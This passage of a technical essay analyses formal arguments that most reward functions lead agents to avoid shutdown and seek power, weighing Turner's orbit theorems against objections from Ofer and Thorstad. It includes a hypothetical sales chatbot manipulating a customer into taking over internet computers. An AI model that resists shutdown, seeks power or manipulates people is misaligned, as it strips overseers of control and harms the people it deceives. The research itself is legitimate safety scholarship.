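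The off/on environment can be treated the same way, with one feature for each final state. If the four rewards are independent normal variables, their distribution is rotation-symmetric in four dimensions. The four options lie in perpendicular directions at the same distance from zero, so their cones have equal size, and "off" is best with probability 1/4. The same rewards can also be described by O's reward and the amounts by which A, B and C exceed it. "Off" is best when all three differences are negative, which has probability 1/8 if the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. With k final states behind "on", the probability is 1/(k + 1) under the first distribution and 1/2^k under the second. For k = 99, that is 1/100 compared with less than one in 10^29.

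The probability that "off" is best rises if we describe a reward function by C's reward and the amounts by which B exceeds C, A exceeds B and O exceeds A. If these numbers are independent and normal with mean zero and equal spread, the probability is 5/16, the chance that a symmetric three-step random walk never falls below its starting point.

Measuring every reward against O's gives shutdown a special role, as a defender of 1/4 can object, but this role is common. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a terminal state as one that the agent cannot leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Under that convention, we draw only the rewards of A, B and C. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, "off" is best with probability 1/8, and if they are uniform between 0 and 1, it is never best.

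### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to what an agent should do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified another, now known as potential-based shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions are

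γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Engineers use shaping to give a learning agent extra guidance without changing what it ought to learn. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, so using it safely requires knowing more about the environment.

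Suppose that, in the off/on environment at γ = 0.9, we lower the reward of the halfway state after "off" by 9 and raise O's reward by 1. The agent visits the halfway state with weight 0.9 and O with weight 8.1, so the value of "off" changes by −8.1 + 8.1 = 0. The original and changed reward functions are different points in the space of seven numbers, but each plan has the same value under both.

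When transitions depend on chance, there is a third kind of redundancy. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching the first state and 0 for the second has the same expected value as a reward of 1/2 for reaching either. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call a change that preserves the expected reward in this way S′-redistribution. They use a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other.

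The redundancy is large. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function that depends on the state, the action and the next state is a list of 4,096 numbers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the dimension left after removing shaping and S′-redistribution as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Here that is 32 × 3 = 96, and ignoring scale removes one more dimension.

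A uniform distribution over reward functions therefore need not be uniform over the preferences they express. For example, if each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the weight vectors fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards the centres of its faces. All vectors in the same direction from zero express the same preferences, so preferences in the corner directions get more probability. With two weights, the directions towards the corners have twice the probability density of the directions along the axes. With n weights the ratio is n^(n/2), which is 100,000 for ten weights.

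Rankings of options can also have unequal probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses among two absorbing states and a forced cycle between two others, and all four states have independent uniform rewards. The cycle is best with probability 7/24, second with probability 10/24 and worst with probability 7/24, because the average of two rewards is more likely to be near the middle than a single reward is. If the six possible rankings were equally likely, the cycle would have probability 1/3 of taking each place.

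Giving every policy equal probability produces yet another answer. In the off/on environment, a policy specifies one of two actions at Start and one of three at each halfway state, so there are 18 policies if we ignore the final states. Half of them begin with "off".

One could instead group reward functions by what they have in common and give each group equal probability, but the grouping depends on the question being asked. Skalse and colleagues (2022) define an invariance partition, which puts two reward functions together if they give the same answer to a chosen question, such as which policy is optimal or how all policies rank. An example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), shows why these two questions can produce different groups. A user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose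 A, so their reward functions belong together if the question is which policy is optimal. But they rank B and C differently, so if A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least favourite.

### Standardizing reward functions

Researchers who train reward functions from human data need to know how close a learned one is to the intended one, and a comparison of raw numbers is misleading for the reasons just given. Gleave and colleagues devised the EPIC distance, which brings each reward function into a standard form before comparing it. For a reward function R, the standard form is

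C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward for leaving s by the same amount everywhere, and the subtracted average cancels this. The remaining terms do the same for the next state and for constant shifts. EPIC then computes the correlation between two standard forms, which removes differences of scale.

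The formula needs a distribution over states and another over actions, and the correlation needs one over transitions. Gleave and colleagues allow any choice but recommend broad distributions. They found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of distributions over transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC compares learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, and that the reward values are unreliable on such transitions. Its method instead standardizes rewards using the environment's own transitions.

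Skalse and colleagues generalized the approach in STARC, a family of distances. Computing one involves applying a linear function that gives the same output for any two reward functions differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution, dividing each output by its length, and measuring how far apart the results are. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Each STARC distance is also at most a constant multiple of any other, so if one is small, the others are too.

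This comes close to a unique answer about which reward functions are similar, but it doesn't provide a unique measure, because many probability distributions are possible over a space with the same distances. The obvious choice is to spread probability evenly over the standardized reward functions, which all have length 1 and so form a sphere. But STARC leaves the standard form and the definition of length open, and changing them has the same effect as changing the features of the orchard. Changing those features also altered distances by no more than constant factors, yet it moved shutdown from 1/4 to 3/8.

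The off/on environment shows the effect within STARC itself. One of STARC's standard forms replaces each action's reward with its advantage over a reference policy, which is how much more reward the agent would get by taking that action once and then following the policy than by following the policy throughout. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random, and "on" is worth δ more than "off" under it. The advantages of "on" and "off" at Start are then δ/2 and −δ/2. The three actions after "on" have advantages b₁, b₂ and b₃ that sum to zero, and all other advantages are zero. "Off" is optimal when −δ is at least γ times the largest b.

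If we spread the standardized reward functions evenly over the sphere, using ordinary Euclidean length, "off" is best with probability 0.304 at γ = 0.9. If the reference policy always chooses "on" at Start and then acts at random, the advantages at Start are 0 and −δ, and the probability is 0.243. Both standard forms are valid in STARC. Drawing the seven original rewards as independent normal variables gives a probability of 0.252.

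Using the standard form that may look most natural amounts to making the IID assumption again, for transitions instead of states. This form is the shortest member, by ordinary Euclidean length, of each group of reward functions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Each group has exactly one. Suppose we draw the reward of every transition independently from the same normal distribution, then take the shortest member of the resulting function's group and scale it to length 1. This gives an even spread over the scaled shortest members.

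Skalse and colleagues also tested how well 223 distances predicted regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward function, using 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for the STARC version that measured length the same way and 0.873 for one that measured length by adding up absolute values. When they measured length by the largest single reward, the correlation for that version of EPIC was only 0.052. These results are a good reason to prefer some distances for comparing reward functions, but they can't justify a prior over reward functions, because the experiment had to draw its random reward functions from some distribution.

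Work on these distances sometimes uses "almost all" without naming a measure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* says that almost all reward functions are at a distance close to 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the same ordering of policies and 1 the opposite ordering. The claim relies on directions in a space with many dimensions usually being close to perpendicular, although by the paper's own formula, perpendicular reward functions are at distance √2/2, or about 0.71. Directions are usually close to perpendicular if they are spread evenly over the sphere, but not under a prior concentrated on variations of one goal, where most pairs of reward functions would be at a distance close to 0.

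### Every smooth prior is uniform in some coordinates

The examples so far changed one distribution into a few others. A theorem by the statistician Murray Rosenblatt from 1952 shows that there is almost no limit to this. Take any distribution over the cube of reward functions whose density p is smooth and positive everywhere. A cumulative distribution function gives the probability that a quantity falls at or below a given value. Apply such functions to the rewards one at a time, each conditional on the rewards before it:

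u₁ = F₁(r₁), u₂ = F₂(r₂ | r₁), …, uₙ = Fₙ(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

Each new number is a reward's position, from 0 to 1, in its conditional distribution given the earlier rewards. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) explains that each number is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier rewards were, so the numbers are independent of one another.

We can confirm this by calculating how the conversion changes volumes. Since uₖ depends only on the first k rewards, the conversion multiplies volumes by the product of the n conditional densities, which is p. A small region of volume dV around r therefore becomes a region of volume p(r) dV, which is the probability of the original region. Because p is positive, the conversion can be reversed, so the u's are valid coordinates for reward functions.

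For example, let two rewards x and y have density (1 + x + y)/2, which makes high rewards more likely and the two rewards slightly dependent. The new coordinates are

u = (3x + x²)/4 and v = (2(1 + x)y + y²)/(3 + 2x),

and in these the distribution is uniform on the square. Starting with y instead gives a different pair of coordinates in which the same distribution is also uniform.

Programmers use the conversion in reverse to generate random samples. *Solutions of the Multivariate Inverse Frobenius–Perron Problem* (2021) describes how to draw uniform random numbers and convert them into samples from the desired distribution. When a program samples reward functions this way, from any prior, the random numbers fed into it are coordinates in which that prior is uniform.

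In the off/on environment, a change to a single coordinate is enough to get any answer. Keep the rewards of A, B and C as they are, and describe O's reward r by

u = (e^(cr) − 1)/(e^c − 1),

where c is any number other than 0. If u and the other rewards are independent and uniform, "off" is best with probability 0.754 at c = 10 and 0.006 at c = −10. By varying c, one can reach any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

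The theorem does not apply to every prior. A prior that puts positive probability on a single reward function, such as one that sets each reward to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, is not uniform in any continuous coordinates. A prior that rules out part of the cube can't be uniform in coordinates that cover all of it. But calling a smooth, positive prior uniform doesn't distinguish it from other such priors unless the coordinates are specified.

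A fair reply is that coordinates designed to make a chosen prior uniform are contrived, and that only natural coordinates should count. The argument for 1/4 then depends on what makes coordinates natural. Simplicity is not enough, since total fruit, weight in grams and difference from shutdown are all simple.

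## Changing what counts as a state or an outcome

Describing a reward function with one number per state requires a list of states, and programmers can list the states of the same robot differently. One might record only whether it is on or off, another where it is, and a third every command it has ever carried out. If each draws an independent reward for every state on their own list, they will disagree about what most reward functions favour.

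### Counting the outcomes on each side

An outcome here is anything to which a reward function can assign its own number. Suppose that in the off/on environment the rewards of the outcomes are IID and continuous, nothing else earns reward, and the agent can choose any outcome. If *a* outcomes are available after "off" and *b* after "on", each of the *a* + *b* outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is optimal with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The description therefore affects this probability only by changing *a* and *b*.

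| What the reward may depend on | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Probability that "off" is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the agent is on or off | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The final state, with B and C treated as one | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| The final state, with O split into m variants | m | 3 | m/(m + 3) |
| The full record of actions and observations | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

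The last row gives 1/2 because the agent still chooses one of three actions after "off". All three lead to O, so a reward function over final states gives them the same reward. If the reward can also depend on the actions, there are three different records to reward, such as "off, then action 2, then O". After "on", each action already leads to its own final state, so including the actions doesn't increase the number of records.

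If the agent can choose among the variants, splitting O can push the probability as close to 1 as we like. Nine variants give 3/4, and 997 give 0.997. If O instead has two variants and a coin toss decides which one the agent gets, "Off" is worth the average of their rewards. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, "Off" is then optimal with probability 3/16. With a large number of equally likely variants, the average is almost always close to 1/2. The other three rewards are all below 1/2 with probability 1/8, so the probability that "Off" is optimal is close to 1/8. If shutdown always leads to the same variant, the others make no difference and the answer is still 1/4.

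Keynes advised applying the principle of indifference to the most finely divided list. If we invent no variants of O, the finest list in the table is the full record, which gives 1/2. The coarsest list also gives 1/2. To get 1/4, we have to use the list of final states, which falls between the two, and we need a reason for choosing it.

### Fifty steps of flipping pixels

Turner works through a larger example in which the differences are extreme. An agent watches a black-and-white image of n × n pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that it sees the same sequence of images whatever it does afterwards. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps control of the image until the end. Turner asks how often flipping pixel 2 first is better than flipping pixel 1 first.

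The answer depends on what the agent's goal can refer to. It might refer to the observation history, the sequence of images the agent sees, or to the action-observation history, which also includes what the agent did. Either goal is a utility function, which assigns a single number to a whole history. A reward function is more limited because it assigns a number to each state, and these numbers are added up over time.

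After its first action, the agent makes 49 more choices, each from n² pixels, so there are (n²)^49 possible sequences of later actions. This is true even if the agent is dead, since it can still choose pixels, though its choices have no effect. There are therefore equally many action-observation histories after pixel 1 and after pixel 2, so with IID utilities each is the better first action half the time.

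Leaving out the actions reduces the count only for pixel 1. All (n²)^49 histories after pixel 1 now look the same, so they count as one. The histories after pixel 2 all remain distinct, because comparing two successive images shows which pixel the agent flipped. For a 100 × 100 image, that leaves one observation history after pixel 1 and 10^196 after pixel 2.

To get the figure for reward functions, Turner puts the time step and an "alive" or "dead" marker into the state, lets the agent stay in its last state forever, and uses average reward. Then only the final image counts. For a 2 × 2 image, Turner assumes that a living agent can reach all 16 possible images, and concludes that survival is better for 16/17 of reward functions. But the agent can reach only 8 of the images, because it flips exactly one pixel at every step and so cannot control whether the final number of black pixels is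 odd or even. The correct fraction is 8/9.

| What the goal may depend on (2 × 2 image) | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Probability that pixel 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29 | about 1 − 3 × 10^−30 |
| Action-observation history | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |

Turner describes instrumental convergence as strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for state-based rewards and nonexistent for utilities over action-observation histories. Even in the moderate case, a living agent can reach about 10^133 final images when the image is 100 × 100. That is far fewer than 10^196, because many histories end in the same image, but it is enough to make survival almost certain to be better.

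These numbers apply even if the agent doesn't die. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first leaves it with only two working pixels. It then has 2^49 (about 6 × 10^14) observation histories to choose from, and the probability that this branch contains the better history is still only about 6 × 10^−182.

A finer description can raise or lower the probability that survival is better than death. If the goal could depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, that probability would be 1/2. Distinguishing final images raises it to 8/9, and distinguishing histories raises it almost to 1. Distinguishing actions as well brings it back to 1/2. Extra detail raises the probability if it mainly separates outcomes that a living agent can choose from, and lowers it if it separates outcomes that only a dead agent can choose from.

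Many utility functions over action-observation histories ignore the actions, and nearly all of these favour survival. But such a function must assign the same utility to every history with the same images, which has probability zero when utilities are drawn IID from a continuous distribution. The finer list includes every goal on the coarser list, but a uniform distribution over the finer list gives those goals no weight.

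Turner concluded that an agent with a randomly drawn utility function over action-observation histories would look as if it were twitching at random. Turner also took the comparison to suggest that the incentive to survive comes from caring about what happens in the world rather than about which actions one takes. This is a plausible claim about kinds of goals, but the argument for it rests on comparing two uniform distributions.

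### Shapes, resources, and being alive or dead

When reward depends only on a few features, such as points scored or boxes moved, two states can have different rewards only if they differ in at least one of those features.

Turner illustrates this with a small grid. The agent can go left, where it can settle on an empty square or a triangle, or right, where it can settle on an empty square, a circle or a star. If the five squares have IID rewards, going right is better with probability 3/5. Reward could instead depend only on the shape under the agent, with one weight for each shape and zero for an empty square. If the three weights are IID and positive, going left is better only when the triangle has the highest weight, so going right is better with probability 2/3.

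The fraction rises because the two empty squares now have the same reward, and neither gives the agent a reason to prefer its side. That leaves one shape against two. If the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, all three are negative with probability 1/8. The agent then prefers an empty square, and the two directions tie. Going right is strictly better with probability 7/12 and going left with probability 7/24, which is still two to one. (Turner's own figures, which come from counting permutations, are lower bounds: at least 1/2 for the squares and at least 2/3 for the shapes.)

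Other features weaken the tendency. In an environment with one final state for a dead agent and 1,000 for a living one, IID rewards over final states give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", the odds are 1 to 1. Turner calls such a description trivial, and few designers would use it alone. But it is one of many descriptions between a single feature and a separate number for every state, and the odds can range from 1 to 1 to 1,000 to 1 depending on how many kinds of living state can receive different rewards.

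Sometimes the fraction of reward functions that give an agent a reason to survive doesn't depend on the number of states. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent and is rewarded according to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If some weight is positive, the agent has to survive to gather that resource. If every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away, after which it has no reason to care whether it loses. If each of k resources is independently equally likely to have a positive or a negative weight, all the weights are negative with probability 1/2^k. StarCraft II has two main resources, minerals and gas, so this probability is 1/4. The game has an astronomical number of positions, but the fraction depends on the number of resources and the signs of their weights.

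### A diary that changes nothing

In the pixel example, recording the agent's actions removed the incentive to survive. A commenter named Ofer noticed that the same trick works on almost any environment and argued about it with Turner in 2021, much of it in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, the forum version of the post *MDPs are not subjective*.

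Ofer's example is a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the contents of the blog count as part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. A diagram of the states and the possible moves between them is then a tree with the same number of branches at every fork. With IID rewards, each branch is equally likely to contain the best outcome, so there is no particular branch that most reward functions favour.

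In the off/on environment, such a log splits O into three states, one for each action (1, 2 or 3) the agent can take after "off". The half of the tree after "off" now has the same shape as the half after "on". By symmetry, "off" is optimal with probability 1/2 at every discount rate.

Turner replied that the log changes nothing if we keep the same beliefs about the agent's goal. Suppose we started with IID rewards over the four final states. In the new description, all three copies of O always have the same reward, because the original rewards did not depend on the log. "Off" is therefore still optimal with probability 1/4. We get 1/2 only if we discard the original distribution and draw new IID rewards for the six logged states.

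Turner accepted that there is no instrumental convergence for most goals over logged states. Any behaviour is easy to reward when the reward can depend on the log, because the reward function can assign 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence of actions and 0 otherwise. It is much harder to find a reward function over Pac-Man's ordinary game screens that makes it optimal to begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

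Ofer did not think this settled the matter, because an action log is a tiny part of the world and adding one should not affect what most goals have in common. Ofer also did not see why a log should be special. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the recorded video is part of the state, the video shows what the robot did just as well as a log would.

Turner pointed out that a robot that blows up can no longer influence the video, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies, whereas the log in Ofer's example would go on recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists. Ofer answered by changing the example again. Instead of destroying the robot, we lock it in a small box where a recorder can still detect what it chooses. The robot can't influence anything outside the box, so it is effectively dead to the rest of the world, but its choices are still recorded.

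According to Ofer, the general condition is that one could work out the agent's whole history of actions from any state it can reach. Every deterministic environment whose dynamics can run backwards meets this condition, except where two actions have the same effect. Turner later made much the same observation about reversible environments that the agent fully observes, and added that reversibility is not enough if the agent sees only part of the state.

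In the off/on environment, the probability depends on what the camera records after shutdown. If shutdown destroys the camera, there is one outcome after "off" and the probability is 1/4. If the camera survives but records only whether the agent took action 1, there are two outcomes and the probability is 2/5. If it records which of the three actions the agent took, there are three outcomes and the probability is 1/2. Under IID rewards, these differences matter as much as the difference between A and B.

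This is a serious problem for IID rewards as a model of goals, because they treat two worlds that differ in one diary entry as no more alike than any other two. Turner's reply avoids the problem for someone who already believes that goals do not depend on the diary. But carrying a distribution over to a new description preserves whatever answer one started with. Someone who started with IID rewards over logged states would carry over 1/2, and could also correctly say that their beliefs had not changed.

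Turner's starting point allows some dependence on the log. Suppose each final state has a uniform reward between 0 and 1, and the log adds anything from 0 to 0.01, in any way. "Off" is certainly optimal if O's reward exceeds each of the other three by at least 0.01, which has probability 0.99⁴/4, or about 0.24. It can be optimal only if O's reward is no more than 0.01 below the highest of the other three, which has probability of about 0.26. So the probability that "Off" is optimal stays close to 1/4 as long as the agent's goal depends only slightly on the log. The environment does not determine how much the goal depends on the log.

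### Where the list of states comes from

*MDPs are not subjective* argues that the list of states is fixed by the format of an agent's observations and actions, together with the dynamics of the task. On this view, anyone who supposes that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is secretly 5 googolplex different states is claiming that reward functions could distinguish all of them. The post concedes that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

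The details of the format can matter a good deal. In the post's version of Pac-Man, the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so dying in a different place or with different dots eaten leads to a different final state. An agent that dies immediately gets one of these screens, while an agent that plays on can still choose among many others. So even if every game ended in death, most reward functions over final screens would favour avoiding the first ghost.

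For a finished system with a known format, the post is right that the list of states is not a matter of taste. A commenter objected that designers still make that choice when they design the interface. They could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost and living happily ever after. Death and survival would then have one outcome each, so most reward functions would no longer favour survival. But the commenter did not think the choice was completely open. An agent that has to play well needs more than three states, designers who want a manageable model will leave out the unread blog, and reasonable encodings between these extremes probably mostly agree.

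Turner answered that the encoding need not be unique. To make predictions, Turner proposed starting with the underlying environment and considering the encodings that designers might give the agent. We would then choose a distribution over reward functions for each encoding, based on the goals we expect the agent to have, and see what the theory predicts. Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the prediction, but did not claim that it would.

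Whether changing the encoding makes a difference depends on the third step. If we draw fresh IID rewards for every encoding, adding an action log raises the figure for "off" from 1/4 to 1/2. If we carry over the same expectations about goals, it stays at 1/4. The procedure avoids arbitrary choices only if we already have definite expectations about goals. The encoding does not supply these, because it determines which reward functions are possible, as Turner also says, but not how likely each one is.

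Using the states to decide which goals to count is also somewhat circular, because engineers often choose the states to suit the goal. For a vehicle chasing a target, they can record both positions, or just the distance between the two and the vehicle's speed. The shorter description is enough if reward depends only on the distance, but not if it also depends on where the chase takes place. When the reward function is unknown, we can't choose the states this way.

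Ofer's example of a salesperson chatbot shows that a small decision about the format can matter a lot. Suppose the state is all the text that the customer and the chatbot have written so far. If that includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, driving the customer away leaves the chatbot with as many possible texts as keeping the customer would, apart from what the customer might have typed. If the record stops when the window closes, driving the customer away leaves only one possible text.

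In a discussion with Ofer, Turner argued that if nothing can stop the chatbot from adding text, there is no instrumental convergence, because nothing that happens in the world changes how many strings the chatbot can write. Ofer replied that if the company rewards the chatbot for the money the customer pays, a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the computers on the internet and keeps anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this example involves only one reward function, and that instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions.

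Both can be right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the fraction as a measure of risk. A company would actually use a reward like the customer's payments, while almost all the reward functions in the IID distribution assign unrelated numbers to unrelated strings of text. We can therefore infer little about an agent trained on customer payments from a fraction of 1/2 over the IID distribution.

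### Dreamland

If the number of states on each side matters so much, a designer could try adding harmless ones. Thorstad uses this idea against the theorem of Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states, while shutdown is a single state that the agent never leaves.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, such as stages in counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave, and nothing it does there affects the outside world. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every pattern of visits possible in either room. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as entering either room is.

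In the off/on environment, replacing O with m dream states makes "off" optimal with probability m/(m + 3), as in the table. With 997 dream states, "off" is optimal for 99.7 percent of reward functions. Being able to move around gives the agent no further benefit, because under average reward it does best to stay in the state with the highest reward. The arithmetic is the same as for Pac-Man's 5 googolplex hidden screens. Turner's answer there was that the extra states do not exist, but that answer doesn't work here, because an engineer could build Dreamland and include its states in the agent's observations.

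Thorstad presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, in which case we can easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but thinks it gives up the style of argument that led to the conclusion about shutdown. If a large network of similar states is no more attractive than a single state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

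The first option is easier to accept than it looks. Dreamland attracts an agent only if some dream state satisfies the agent's goal better than anything outside does. An agent that cares only about making paperclips gains nothing from any dream state, however many there are, so teaching it about Dreamland would not help. A defender can therefore accept what the theorem implies about randomly drawn goals but deny that Dreamland is a remedy for an agent with a particular goal. But this defence also weakens the original argument, because its conclusion that agents would resist shutdown was based on the same random goals.

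The better reply is that similar states have similar rewards. Suppose the rewards of all the dream states lie between x and x + 0.01, where x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rewards of A, B and C are independent and uniform as before. Access to all of Dreamland is worth at most 0.01 more than access to a single state with reward x, so the probability that "off" is optimal lies between 0.25 and 0.26, whether there are ten dream states or a googolplex. The tendency to stay on remains, and it no longer depends on how finely Dreamland is divided into states.

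Thorstad is right that this argument no longer relies on the number of states alone. It also assumes that A, B and C differ in ways that matter to the agent, while the dream states do not. If we assume instead that the rewards of A, B and C also lie within 0.01 of one another, and keep a single shutdown state, the probability that "off" is optimal is between 0.49 and 0.50. The tendency to avoid shutdown almost disappears, even though the graph still has one state on one side and three on the other, as in the original example. A defender of the reply therefore has to argue that the world outside contains more differences that an agent might care about than shutdown does. That is easy to believe of most goals people can think of, but it is a claim about how agents come to value things, an objection Thorstad raises separately.

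## Counting permutations instead of assigning probabilities

Every figure for "off" so far has come from a distribution over reward functions, and the principle of indifference has not settled which distribution to use. Turner and colleagues try to avoid choosing one. They start from a single reward function, list every way of assigning the same rewards to different states, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, whatever reward function they start from, at least as many of the listed reward functions favour it as favour any other action. Mathematicians call such a list an orbit, which is why Thorstad describes the model as orbital.

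### The orbit of (10, 5, 0)

Suppose Pac-Man either dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of a reward function that gives these outcomes 10, 5 and 0, respectively. Because the three numbers are different, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign them to the outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
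|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six permutations and staying alive in the other four. The counts are the same for any three different numbers. If some rewards are equal, the orbit is smaller: the orbit of (1, 0, 0) has three members, and that of (1, 1, 1) has only one. In the off/on environment, there are 5,040 ways to assign seven different rewards to the seven states, and under average reward "off" is best in 1,260 of them, or a quarter.

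To state the general definition, let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function. For instance, f₁(R) could be 1 if "on" is optimal for R and 0 otherwise, with f₂ defined the same way for "off". Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" reward functions if, for every R,

#{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) > f₂(R′)} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) < f₂(R′)},

where # means "the number of". Members for which the two are equal count for neither side.

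This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because a tie is enough. The inequality can hold in both directions at once, so Turner and colleagues usually add a condition under which the reverse inequality fails. But it is also much stronger, because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, including the orbits of odd reward functions.

The comparison also involves only two quantities at a time, and majorities can run in a circle, as they can in elections. Suppose an orbit has three members, on which quantity A takes the values 1, 2, 3, quantity B takes 3, 1, 2, and quantity C takes 2, 3, 1. Then A is larger than B on two of the three members, B is larger than C on two, and C is larger than A on two.

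Distributions have orbits too. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are uniform between 0 and 1, but O's reward tends to be higher because its ninth power is uniform instead. "Off" is then best with probability 3/4. If we permute only the four final states, the orbit contains three other distributions, in which A, B or C has the higher reward on average. Under each of these, "off" is best with probability 1/12, so "on" is more likely to be best under three of the four distributions.

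Turner and colleagues' claims about prior beliefs are of this kind. They can hold even for someone who is certain which reward function the agent has, since certainty is also a distribution. But someone with good evidence for the distribution that favours "off" should still expect "off", because the other three distributions in the orbit are beliefs they do not hold.

### Why the larger set wins

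In the off/on environment under average reward, at least as many reward functions in any orbit favour "on" as favour "off". If "off" is strictly best, O has a higher reward than A, B and C. Swapping the rewards of O and A gives A the highest reward, which makes "on" strictly best. Swapping again restores the original, so different reward functions produce different results. Each member of the orbit that favours "off" is therefore paired with its own member that favours "on".

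We could also have swapped O with B or with C. Each swap makes the state exchanged with O the unique best, so different swaps never produce the same member. At least three members therefore favour "on" for each one that favours "off". "Off" is strictly best in at most a quarter of any orbit, and in exactly a quarter if the four final rewards are all different. Equal rewards can only lower the share. For example, if the final states have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 in some order, the orbit has six members. Three are ties, and in the other three O has reward 0 and "on" is strictly best.

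### The theorems of 2021

In a larger environment, we have to say when one set of options counts as larger than another. Turner and colleagues describe each option by its visit distribution, the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. In their main example, the agent can go left to a pair of states, where it can alternate between the two or settle in only one of them. It can also go right to a matching pair, where it can alternate or settle in either state. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every option on the left into one on the right, leaving one option on the right unmatched.

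Their result about keeping options open applies at every discount rate. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action or one with the same effect. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in every orbit. If a also leads to an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then a is optimal more often than a′ in at least one orbit.

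The off/on environment meets these conditions, because swapping O with A, and one halfway state with the other, turns "off" into "on, then action 1". So "on" is optimal for at least as many reward functions in each orbit as "off" is, whatever the discount rate. This guarantees "on" only half of each orbit, while the simpler argument for average reward guaranteed three quarters. The guarantee is weaker because the three options after "on" share a halfway state, so we can't swap "off" with one of them and leave the other two unchanged. This fits the earlier results for IID rewards, where the probability that "off" is optimal was above 1/4 at lower discount rates but never above 1/2.

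The theorem for average reward has conditions that are easier to meet, because only the agent's long-run pattern of visits to states matters. Settling in one state gives that state a frequency of 1, and alternating between two gives each 1/2. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares a state with any outside pattern that could be uniquely best. Then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set at least as much as in the smaller one. So if an agent can settle in several different states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions favour settling somewhere else. Shutdown is usually a single state of this kind.

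### Power and the one-way street

Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about power, which they define as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions with bounded rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step. If the options from one state contain a copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. One action seeks POWER compared with another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

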